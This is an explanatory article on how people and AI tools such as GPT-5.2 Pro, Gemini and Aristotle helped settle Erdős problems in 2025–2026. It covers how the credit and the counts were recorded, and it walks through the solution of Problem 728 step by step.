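# Who did what when people and AI solved Erdős problems in early 2026

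## What are the Erdős problems, and what happened to them in early 2026?

The Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left for others to answer. Most belong to number theory, the study of whole numbers, or to combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things. The website erdosproblems.com lists more than 1,100 of them by number and labels each one open or solved. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped people move about 100 of them from open to solved. Much of that help was finding old solutions that nobody had connected with the problem. The rest was mathematics of varying novelty, which people and AI usually worked out together, though AI produced a few of the solutions with little human input.

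### Erdős and his questions

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, stayed with friends and owned almost nothing. He posed thousands of questions in published papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, according to Quanta Magazine's August 2026 article *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, says Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers. Many contain open problems, some of which are just remarks after a technical lemma asking whether someone could improve it.

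The questions are often easy to state. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) gives the example of whether 4/n is the sum of three unit fractions (fractions with 1 on top) for every whole number n from 2 upwards. This is true for n = 5, because 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. But checking individual values of n, however many, can't prove that it is true for all of them.

Erdős offered prizes for hundreds of his problems, from a token $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he thought hard or important. The Combinatorics Foundation now pays the prizes, but only after a reputable journal has published the solution. Bloom considers the amounts a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős found a problem, but notes that Erdős was not always consistent.

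Some of the problems turned out to be very important. In 1974 Erdős paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for solving one of them. Decades later Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work that grew mainly out of that solution (Quanta Magazine, 2017). The unit distance problem, number 90 on the site, is also central. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, or in symbols that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3). Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and later $500. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues,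 2026), Noga Alon thought it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem.

At the other extreme, hardly anyone had looked at some of the problems since Erdős wrote them down. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, February 2026) that most are individual problems whose solutions need not have wider implications. A solution to an obscure one is rarely worth sending to a journal, so it can go unnoticed. Adamczewski and Bloom concede in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But in April 2026 Bloom published a list of ten favourites because some people had concluded from the AI solutions that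 all the problems were trivial. The fact that someone has solved an Erdős problem therefore gives very little idea of how hard it was.

### Bloom's website

Bloom works on the overlap between number theory and combinatorics at the University of Manchester. He had always found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. A Hungarian institute had collected scans of many of the papers, and UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* gathers 170 problems from one branch of combinatorics, but nobody had put all the problems in one place. In early 2023 Bloom began a list for his own use. He put it online so he could reach it from anywhere, half expecting nobody else to visit, and had ChatGPT write the code. The site opened with a couple of hundred problems. Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting,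 difficult problems".

Building the list took mathematical judgement. Bloom aims to include the interesting questions Erdős asked, rather than all of them, and usually requires that a problem make sense on its own. He also includes some problems that other people posed and Erdős liked to repeat. Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, so Bloom chose the most sensible version of the question. He also reworded statements he found unclear or long-winded, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. Anyone who solves a problem from the site is therefore solving Bloom's version of it, which is normally, but not necessarily, the question Erdős had in mind.

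The labels "open" and "solved" also need careful reading. "Open" means that the site records no solution, and Bloom warns visitors to search the literature themselves before they put much effort into a problem. In an online discussion among Bloom, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), Bloom wrote that it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" whether a problem counts as solved when someone has proved the statement for all large whole numbers and only a finite computation remains.

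By August 2025 the site held nearly a thousand problems, about a third of them solved, according to Terence Tao's blog post *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*. Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is perhaps the best-known living mathematician. Progress was already steady before AI played much of a part. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems went from open to solved, some because somebody had rediscovered or verified an older proof.

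That same month, at colleagues' suggestion, Bloom added a comment section under each problem. Visitors can also mark a problem as tractable or difficult, or say that they are working on it (see Bloom's *Erdős Problem #164*). The comments brought together people who would otherwise have been unlikely to meet. One was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-support company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade before. In early November 2025 he posted progress, made without AI, on Problem 1102, which concerns sets of square-free numbers. (A number is square-free if no prime factor repeats, so 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is square-free but 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not.) Tao thought he had found a flaw in the argument, but accepted after a quick exchange that van Doorn was right.

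Other regulars included Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge. Barreto worked with his friend Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics in college but left before finishing. To Bloom's surprise, hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available AI produced most of the new results up to the spring of 2026, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were following the site closely.

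### Models, prompts and Lean

The AI systems involved were mostly large language models, or models for short, which are trained on text and answer in text. The main ones were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which people use through ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini. A prompt is the instructions and question that a person gives to the model. When asked for a proof, a model will usually supply something that looks like one, but many of these solutions are wrong. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped run a test of models on research problems in February 2026, told Scientific American that models come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it.

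Lean offers one way of finding out. It is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Here is a complete statement with its proof:

`example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The word `example` introduces a claim that has no name. The claim is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which tells Lean to calculate both sides and check that they are equal. If you change the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the line. Most Erdős problems involve claims about infinitely many numbers or sets, so calculation alone can't prove them, and the proof has to be a chain of logical steps that may run to thousands of lines. People writing these proofs can use Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics already written in Lean.

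This appeals to mathematicians because they do not have to take a stranger's word. No researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so people tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". The problem is acute on a website where anyone may post a proof.

Somebody first has to translate the mathematics into Lean. Translating either a statement or a proof is called formalization. Lean can then confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the problem Erdős or Bloom intended. Mathematicians call a mismatch a misformalization, which means the proof is valid but solves a different problem.

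Writing Lean by hand is slow, and the company Harmonic built an AI system, Aristotle, that can help. Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Aristotle*. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) explains that a user can supply a file of Lean statements without proofs, and Aristotle tries to fill in the proofs while leaving the rest of the file alone. Aristotle complements a model such as GPT-5.2 Pro, which people mostly used to get arguments in ordinary mathematical English.

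### From October 2025 to February 2026

The main events took about four months.

- October 2025: Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, comes across Problem 339 and thinks it looks too easy to be open. He asks ChatGPT, which points him to a published solution. With Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, he goes on to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.
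- November 2025: Sawhney and Sellke contribute two chapters on Erdős problems to a longer report on AI in research, Bubeck, Lupsasca and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.
- December 2025: Barreto and Price start giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announces a solution to Problem 333, believing it to be the first that a model has found autonomously, which is to say that the mathematical ideas came from the AI even though people chose the problem and wrote the prompts. A few hours later another user points out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a paper of 1977.
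- 4 January 2026: Barreto and Price have a solution to Problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others, from GPT-5.2 Pro. This time nobody can find an earlier proof of it.
- January 2026: A team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind reports on running Gemini over 700 problems with the open label. The team counts four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten.
- 12 February 2026: Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 problems to solved since October. The figure comes from the AI contributions wiki, a public page that Tao started to sort such work by kind.

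Semafor repeated the number the next day under a headline about AI solving "tens of unsolved math problems", although most of the help had been literature search and Scientific American could point to only "at least two" original proofs with little human input. Even the new proofs from January were modest by the standards of research mathematics. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports the general view that the problems were easy targets, and describes Problem 728 as minor and within reach of known methods.

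In February, Scientific American wrote that AI was still "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 especially hard Erdős problems that were open in August, 17 of which people and AI systems had solved by late October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

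### The work behind a solved problem

An announcement that AI has solved a problem runs together several jobs, which different people may do, with or without a model:

1. Choosing and stating the problem. Erdős asked the question and Bloom worded it, but somebody still has to pick it out of several hundred open ones. Sawhney chose Problem 339 on a professional's hunch that it was too easy.
2. Prompting. Somebody decides what to tell the model, how often to ask again, and which answers to keep.
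3. Checking. A mathematician can read the proof, Lean can check a formalization, or a model can look for errors in its own or another model's answer. These do not give the same assurance. Price says that he lacks the mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and Barreto has helped him find people who can.
4. Searching the literature. With Problem 339 the search came first and was the whole solution. With Problem 333 it came after the announcement and undid it.
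5. Writing up. Somebody has to turn a chat transcript or a Lean file into something that other mathematicians can read, and may hand part of that job to a model as well. Sothanaphan had ChatGPT write up the result on Problem 728.
6. Taking credit. Names go on papers, on the problem's page and in press announcements, and they need not match the names of the people who did the other five jobs. On the paper with the original unit distance proof, the author was simply "OpenAI".

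## How much of the work did the AI do, according to the public record?

The figure of about 100 counts every kind of AI help equally, whether a model wrote a whole proof or found a forgotten paper. Scientific American broke the figure down only loosely. Most of the help was literature searches. In many other cases, a model combined known theorems into a new or better solution, often in dialogue with the mathematician prompting it. "At least two" cases were new proofs with little human input.

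A literature search can settle a problem without any new mathematics. Gemini, for example, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author had solved Problem 1089 without knowing it. The AI did none of the mathematics in that solution, though the problem might have stayed listed as open for years without the search. Other searches are harder to classify, because an old theorem found at the right moment can be a large part of a new proof. Once or twice, a model has pointed Sutherland to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on, so he thinks it is a mistake to call the models just search engines.

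Tao gave a lower figure a month later, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Terence Tao*, that people had solved "fifty-odd" problems with AI assistance and that about six hundred were still open. He said almost all of the fifty had practically no literature. Erdős had posed the question once or twice, and anyone who tried it hadn't written up their work. This suggests Tao was leaving out problems for which AI only found an existing solution, which would make the two figures compatible. If so, roughly half of the 100 involved some new mathematics, and a model did most of the work on "at least two" of those. Two is a minimum, since the Google DeepMind team alone had counted four new solutions in January.

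It is also unclear how many of the 100 would have changed label without AI. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, there were 111 changes from open to solved, or between five and six a month. In the four and a half months to mid-February there were about 100, or around 22 a month, which is four times the earlier rate. But Bloom had added the comment section in August, and the first AI successes brought many new visitors in October, so more people were looking at the problems, with or without a model.

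### The wiki's categories

The figure comes from Tao's AI contributions wiki, the closest thing to a public record of who did what. Contributors stopped updating it after 30 June 2026. By then, according to the anonymous briefing *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), they were recording the AI's main role in the mathematics, any secondary help it gave, and the status of the result. The status could be a full solution, a candidate solution, a partial result, an incorrect proof or an argument with major gaps.

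*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts the entries from the final data. Tao co-wrote the survey, so it is not an independent check on the wiki. A problem can have several entries in one category, for instance when two people worked on it with different models.

| Category | Problems | Entries | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|---|
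| AI standalone | 57 | 61 | "Non-significant" human involvement; no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 | "Non-significant" human involvement; comparable work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 | "Non-significant" human involvement; comparable work known beforehand |
| Human-AI collaboration | 116 | 132 | "Significant" human involvement, with or without earlier work |
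| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI help in looking for earlier or related work |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 | Translation of a proof or result into a language such as Lean |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | AI help with wording or exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | AI help with calculations |

The appendix to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognized case of an autonomous AI solution for which nobody could find earlier literature. Tao wrote in early January that in most previous cases someone had later found a published solution. So there was one widely accepted case in the first days of January, compared with 57 problems listed under the standalone heading at the end of June.

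That is a big increase, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 57 may include partial results and proofs that turned out to be wrong. The growth also wasn't steady. In March Tao told Patel that models had solved problems in one shot for about a month and then stopped doing so. He knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem, which had produced minor observations and some old solutions but no further purely AI proofs.

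The three categories with "non-significant" human involvement add up to 118 problems. For 61 of these, more than half, other people had already done comparable work, a loose term that covers similar results as well as identical ones. For 81 problems, nobody knew of comparable work when the AI produced its answer, but somebody has since found such work for 24 of them, or about three in ten. That proportion can still rise as people keep looking.

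Formalization is the largest category, but an entry there reveals little about who had the ideas.

Adding up the whole column gives 507, far more problems than AI could have solved. Quanta Magazine found 565 problems under "solved" in August 2026, whenever they were solved, and people had already solved about a third of the nearly thousand problems on the site a year earlier. The total is inflated partly because a single problem can appear in several categories. Problem 728, for example, had AI help with the argument, the Lean proof and the write-up.

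Excluding formalization, rewriting and computation leaves 311 entries, but the number of solved problems on the site rose by only a little over 200 that year. Many of the entries must therefore overlap, fall short of a full solution, or concern problems that were already solved.

The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried, so readers can't tell whether its 57 successes came from 600 attempts or 60,000. Tao warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the models' successes are scattered among a great many unreported failures. Tao and his co-authors tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the rest. A reader can calculate a success rate from those numbers but not from the wiki, whose editors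 say it is not a benchmark. Epoch AI (2026) has since fixed a list of 68 hard Erdős problems in advance, and it publishes the full transcript for some of its own successful attempts.

Entries can also change category when somebody finds an old paper. Even accounts of the same published study can differ. Jiang and colleagues divide the Google DeepMind team's 13 solutions into five new and eight old, instead of four and nine, so at least one problem counts as new mathematics in one account and a rediscovery in the other.

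Finally, the age of a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty. Tao listed this among the wiki's caveats in January, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A model that solves a problem open for 50 years may be the first to try it.

### When is human involvement significant?

The table depends heavily on what counts as "significant". Jiang and colleagues use the wiki's labels without setting a threshold of their own. The threshold can't be zero, because somebody at least had to choose each problem and decide that the answer was worth posting. The wiki's contributors had to judge how much more than this a person could do before the contribution counted as significant.

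It can be hard to tell how much of the work the AI did, as with Problem 728. Tao wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", but he added qualifications. The successful answer came after feedback on an initial attempt, and it answered the problem "in the spirit" that Erdős had intended, as the website's community had reconstructed it. Other people on the site had therefore helped to settle what the question was before the model could answer it satisfactorily.

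There was then some confusion over whether a person had also supplied a mathematical observation that led to the proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Barreto clarified that this was a misunderstanding and that the result had not depended on any human observation. If he had said the opposite, there would have been a good case for calling the solution a collaboration, even though the proof and the Lean file would have been identical. Readers can't tell from the finished mathematics how much a person contributed, so they need a record of the prompts or the word of the person who wrote them.

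Even with a complete record, two careful people could disagree about how much of the work the AI did. Turning a badly worded question into a sensible one takes mathematical skill, and a proof of the wrong version would have been worth little. But mathematicians do not usually credit the person who clarifies a question with answering it. Tao's description follows this convention, which is reasonable as long as "autonomous" refers to the ideas in the proof and not to the whole job.

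For the same reason, little can be concluded from the near tie between the 118 problems with non-significant human involvement and the 116 with significant involvement. Moving two problems from the first group to the second would reverse the order. The numbers do suggest that both ways of working were common by June, whereas in early January people were still discussing a first clear example of a new solution by AI alone.

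### Tao's spectrum

The wiki's categories concern who did the work, not how hard the work was. Tao put the two together in January 2026 in a post on the social network Mastodon. There were by then enough examples, he wrote, to see "an empirical tradeoff" between the level of AI involvement in a solution and the difficulty or novelty of that solution. He described a spectrum with four levels:

1. AI finds the solution completely autonomously. These solutions are short and mostly follow a standard technique. In many cases, though not all, people found earlier work that proved a very similar result by a similar method.
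2. AI modifies an existing solution, which may come from a person or from another AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one, or optimize the parameters of a proof, which means choosing the numbers in the argument more carefully to get a stronger result.
3. People and AI tools interact in complex ways. The AI provides crucial calculations or proves key steps, and together they reach a moderately complicated and novel solution to an open problem.
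4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means. AI helps with secondary tasks such as code, numerical work, references or pictures.

So the more of the mathematics the AI did, the easier or more familiar that mathematics tended to be. The spectrum also shows better than the figure of 100 what "AI helped" could mean. Without the AI, a paper of the kind at the bottom of the list might have lacked some pictures and taken a few more days, while the people behind an autonomous solution would have had only a question and a prompt.

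Tao's post is one expert's reading of a few dozen cases, and he gave no measure of difficulty or novelty. Such a measure would be hard to produce because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, experts can need time and attention to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. Few people are better placed than Tao to make that judgement, but he was judging a list he had started himself. Nobody seems to have had other mathematicians grade the same solutions without knowing which ones came from AI.

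### Easy problems and the tradeoff

People may have used AI differently on easy and hard problems, so the spectrum doesn't show that the models of January 2026 could only do easy mathematics by themselves. According to The Decoder, Tao explained the tradeoff in a follow-up post as partly a selection effect, because autonomous AI is cheap to run on many problems at once and so suits the long tail of obscure ones, which often have straightforward solutions.

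An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 500 obscure open problems and 100 well-studied ones, and that any attempt has a 2 percent chance of solving an obscure problem and a 1 percent chance of solving a well-studied one, whether or not a person works with the AI. If somebody runs a model once on each of the 600 problems, it will solve on average ten obscure problems and one well-studied one. Meanwhile, mathematicians, who care mostly about the well-studied problems, make 300 attempts at those with AI as a partner and solve three on average. Ten of the 11 autonomous solutions are then to obscure problems, and all three joint solutions are to well-studied ones. This looks just like Tao's tradeoff, even though working with a person made no difference to the model's chance of success.

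Selection can also arise because a problem's difficulty determines how much people do. If a model solves an easy problem at the first attempt, there is nothing left for a person to do and the solution is recorded as autonomous. If the first attempt fails, a person may contribute an idea or a correction, and any solution that follows is recorded as a collaboration. One would therefore expect jointly solved problems to be harder even if everyone chose their problems at random.

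Selection could therefore produce the whole tradeoff, but there is some evidence that it didn't. The three attempts Tao described to Patel covered every problem, including the hard ones, and still produced no new solution by AI alone. In the invented example, three runs over the 100 well-studied problems would solve three on average and none only about one time in 20, so the models' real chances on such problems were probably well below 1 percent. Meanwhile, people were still solving the occasional problem in long exchanges between several humans and several AI tools. For example, one person might have a model propose a strategy, and another might use a different model to criticize it.

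Tao also offered a reason why people would make more of a difference on harder problems. A mathematician who can't solve a problem outright will normally make partial progress and continue from there. He found the models "really bad" at this, because they either solved the problem or failed. That matters little if the proof is short, but a long proof usually depends on somebody recognizing which half-finished argument is worth keeping. The evidence is still weaker than a proper comparison, since the joint efforts probably also spent more time on each problem. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to give the same problems to models alone and to models with people, and allow both the same amount of work, but none of the published counts comes from such a test.

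The tradeoff described the models of a particular month. Tao estimated in January that only 1 or 2 percent of the open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. He expected each big advance in the models to solve a few more, and that happened in the spring. In May, Barreto and Price co-wrote a paper with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others that resolved Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The result was more significant than the one for Problem 728, and it still fits the spectrum quite well, because *AI and Math State of the Art* credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the method's starting point and professional mathematicians worked on the paper.

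The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in the same month is an exception. OpenAI's internal model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. According to Quanta Magazine, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper, he would have recommended it "without any hesitation" for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals. By January's standards, the solution had as much AI involvement as those at the top of Tao's list and more novelty than most of the papers at the bottom.

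Selective reporting matters much less for a case like this, because one difficult and original proof is enough to show that a model can find one, however many attempts failed before it. Estimating how often a model succeeds requires negative results as well as wins, and Tao had complained in March that AI companies publish only the wins.

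## Who did what in the solution of Problem 728?

Problem 728 is about factorials. The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The problem involves three whole numbers a, b and n, where a + b is bigger than n by k = a + b − n. The question is how large k can be if a! × b! has to divide n! × k! exactly.

For example, let n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, so k = 2. Then 7! × 5! = 604,800 and 10! × 2! = 7,257,600, exactly 12 times as much, so these numbers work. The numbers n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4 also give k = 2, but they fail because 8! × 2! = 80,640 is 4⅔ times 6! × 4! = 17,280.

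The size of k is best compared with log n, the natural logarithm of n, which grows very slowly (for n = 10^100 it is only about 230). Erdős had shown that if a! × b! divides n!, then k is at most a constant multiple of log n. Counting factors of 2 is enough to prove this. The number of times 2 divides n! is n minus the number of 1s in the binary form of n. For 10, which is 1010 in binary, that gives 10 − 2 = 8. So if a! × b! divides n!, then a + b can't exceed n by more than the number of 1s in a and b together, and neither has more than about 1.44 log n binary digits. The question in Problem 728 is how large k can be if a! × b! only has to divide n! × k!, which is an easier condition to meet.

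Nat Sothanaphan sets out the answer from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Choose any constants C₁ and C₂ with 0 < C₁ < C₂, and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then infinitely many triples (a, b, n) meet these conditions:

- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!
- C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n
- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n

For instance, if C₁ = 2, C₂ = 3 and n = 10^100, the excess would have to be between 461 and 690. If ε = 0.1, a and b would each have to be between 10 and 90 percent of n.

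### Trivial solutions and the intended question

The third condition repairs the question, which first appeared in a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. Without an upper limit on a and b, the problem has trivial solutions. The simplest is b = n. The excess is then a + n − n = a, so the condition is that a! × n! divides n! × a!, which is true for every a because the two products are equal. Setting a = n as well makes the excess n, which is far more than any fixed multiple of log n when n is large.

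Forbidding only b = n wouldn't be enough, because some easy solutions have both a and b bigger than n. For example, when n = 4, a = 5 and b = 9, the excess is 10, and 4! × 10! is twice 5! × 9!. Keeping a and b below (1 − ε)n excludes both kinds of easy solution.

Tao described Erdős's version as misformulated. He wrote that people had reconstructed the problem in its intended spirit only in the last few months, which he thought helped explain why nobody had published a solution. According to Sothanaphan, the statement on the website was still vague when Barreto announced the first result on 4 January 2026, and participants in the comment thread settled on the intended version only afterwards.

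The proof establishes more than the repaired question requires, so it probably did not matter if the community settled on a version that suited the AI. In the proof, a and b are both very close to n/2, so they would satisfy almost any reasonable rule against large values. The constants C₁ and C₂ can be arbitrarily large, so the result also covers stricter readings of "how large".

### From the first prompt to the Lean proof

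Sothanaphan recorded the order of events in an appendix to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, based on the public comment thread.

| Date (2026) | What people supplied | What AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Barreto and Price chose the problem and prompted GPT-5.2 Pro | An argument in ordinary mathematical language for one reading of the question |
| By 4 January | Barreto gave the argument to Aristotle and announced the result | A Lean proof of that reading |
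| 4–5 January | Participants in the thread agreed which question Erdős had meant and judged the result partial | No recorded contribution |
| 5 January | Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the agreed question | The answer yes, with a revised argument |
| 5–6 January | Barreto ran Aristotle on the revised argument | A Lean proof of the agreed question |
| 6 January | Boris Alexeev, another participant, ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it | A new, simpler Lean proof |

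It is unclear how much each of the two friends contributed to the first step. Quanta Magazine credits both with getting the solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, whereas Sothanaphan names only Barreto as the operator of the AI systems. The friends were working through problems in batches at the time, so they may not have chosen 728 because of any particular insight into factorials.

The model's first attempt already had a Lean proof, but it answered a different reading of the question, which Lean cannot detect. It would be easy to misread Tao's mention of "some feedback from an initial attempt" as meaning that people had corrected a mistake in the model's proof.

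The follow-up prompt specified which question to answer and included a suggestion that the existing argument might extend to it. That suggestion was a very weak hint, since checking whether a method that works in one case also works in a neighbouring one is an obvious first step for a mathematician. Barreto says he didn't tell the model how to do this, and Tao backed his account.

Aristotle's contribution is harder to judge than GPT-5.2 Pro's. An informal proof can leave small steps to the reader, but a Lean proof can't, so Aristotle must have filled in a good deal of detail, though it is unclear how much of that was routine. Sothanaphan later used ChatGPT to produce a readable proof from Alexeev's simplified Lean file, so the argument had been through Aristotle at least twice since GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the original. The readable proof is a good explanation of why the theorem is true, but it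 is less reliable as evidence of which ideas came from which system.

### How the proof works

The proof uses only triples of the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the excess is k, as required. Both examples at the start of this section have this form with k = 2, one with m = 5 and the other with m = 4.

The condition can be rewritten using binomial coefficients. "r choose s" is the number of ways to choose s things out of r, and equals r!/(s! × (r − s)!). After cancelling, the triple works exactly when "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m". For k = 2, the triple works when m = 5, because 252/21 = 12, but not when m = 4, because 15 doesn't divide 70.

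One whole number divides another if every prime factor of the first occurs at least as often in the second. For example, 21 = 3 × 7 divides 252 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 7, but 15 = 3 × 5 doesn't divide 70 = 2 × 5 × 7, because 70 has no factor of 3. The proof therefore takes each prime p separately and compares how many times it occurs in each number.

Ernst Kummer found in 1852 that the number of times p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p, which uses powers of p in place of powers of 10. In base 3, for example, 5 is written 12, since 5 = 1 × 3 + 2. Adding 12 + 12 gives 101 with two carries, so "10 choose 5", which is 252, has two factors of 3. The number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so "8 choose 4", which is 70, has no factor of 3. Aristotle didn't have to prove Kummer's theorem, because Mathlib already contained it.

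We can find the number needed by writing "m + k choose k" as the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. Multiples of p are spread evenly, so k consecutive numbers contain about as many factors of p as the numbers from 1 to k do. Dividing by k! cancels nearly all of them, leaving at most as many as there are in whichever of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k has the most.

So it is enough to find an m such that, for every prime p, doubling m in base p produces at least as many carries as the number of times p divides any one of the next k numbers.

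If p is bigger than 2k, this is automatic. For example, when k = 2, p = 7 and m = 47, the number m + 2 = 49 has two factors of 7, so we need two carries when we double 47 in base 7. Because 47 is just below 49, both of its base-7 digits, 6 and 5, are large. Doubling a digit that is more than half of 7 causes a carry, so we get the two we need. The same argument works whenever one of the k numbers after m is divisible by a high power of a prime bigger than 2k.

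For primes p up to 2k, the proof relies on the digits of a typical m. About half of its digits in base p will be at least p/2, and each of these causes a carry. Suppose m is about 10^100 and k = 230. In base 2, m has about 333 digits, so we can expect at least 166 carries. Among 230 consecutive numbers, the one with the most factors of 2 will usually have about eight. The largest prime up to 2k is 457. In that base m has only 38 digits, but we can still expect about 19 carries, and it would be unusual for any of the 230 numbers to have two factors of 457.

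Some values of m are bad because they have too few large digits in some base or sit just below a number divisible by an exceptionally high power of a small prime. The last step is to count the bad values between M and 2M, for a large M. The count treats digits like coin tosses, where the chance of getting less than half the expected number of heads falls very quickly as the number of tosses grows. The high powers are also rare. The total number of bad values for all primes up to 2k is still smaller than the number of values between M and 2M, so at least one good m remains. Repeating this for larger and larger M produces infinitely many triples.

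This proves that suitable numbers exist but doesn't construct any. The estimates are also loose, and hold only for numbers far larger than 10^100. This is enough because the problem asks only for infinitely many examples. Tao noticed that the argument could also handle values of k much larger than any constant multiple of log n.

### Pomerance's older method

Hardly any of these ingredients were new. In 2015 Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College, published *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. He proved that for any fixed k of at least 1, m + k divides "2m choose m" for almost all m, meaning that the proportion of exceptions up to x shrinks to zero as x grows. His proof uses Kummer's theorem. He handled the primes from 2k upwards using the last digits of m, and the smaller primes by showing that most m have many carries and that high powers are rare. The AI proof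 has the same plan.

Pomerance also remarked that the proof wasn't difficult to extend to the whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k), and that k could grow with m if it grew slowly enough. Since "m + k choose k" is this product divided by k!, it divides "2m choose m" whenever the product does. A reader in 2015 was therefore close to Problem 728, but still had to find out whether log m grows slowly enough.

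Erdős had set a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, and the solutions published in 1968 already show that the product divides "2m choose m" for almost all m when k is a small enough multiple of log m. So if C₂ is small, the theorem for Problem 728 follows from these solutions in one line. They don't give the same result for arbitrarily large constants.

Participants in the thread asked Pomerance about the AI proof. He replied on 11 January, five days after Aristotle had finished, that a similar result should follow from his 2015 argument together with one extra lemma. The lemma was the same as the step in the AI proof that uses k! to cancel most of the factors of p. He wrote out the details in a short note, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, whose version of 27 January has two theorems, both for almost all m:

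- The whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides "2m choose m" for all k up to about 0.72 log m.
- The number "m + k choose k" divides it for all k up to exp(0.8 √(log m)), where exp(x) means e to the power x.

At m = 10^100, the first formula gives about 166 and the second about 187,000. The second eventually exceeds every multiple of log m, so it more than settles Problem 728. The first can't exceed large multiples of log m, because its coefficient of 0.72 is the best possible. The cancellation by k! therefore extends the old method from small constants to all constants, and is probably the most important thing that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle added.

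Pomerance's addition isn't deep. The lemma takes about half a page, and he had described even his original results as "not particularly deep". But he wrote the note after people had told him about the AI proof, and extending a method is much easier when you know that the extension exists. The note shows that an expert could have solved the problem with the tools of 2015, but not that anybody was about to. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle still gave the first known answer to the question itself.

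### Was it "more or less" autonomous?

Tao's phrase is a good description if it refers to the proof. As far as the record shows, people contributed no lemmas or estimates and repaired no broken steps. They carried text from GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, which a short program could have done.

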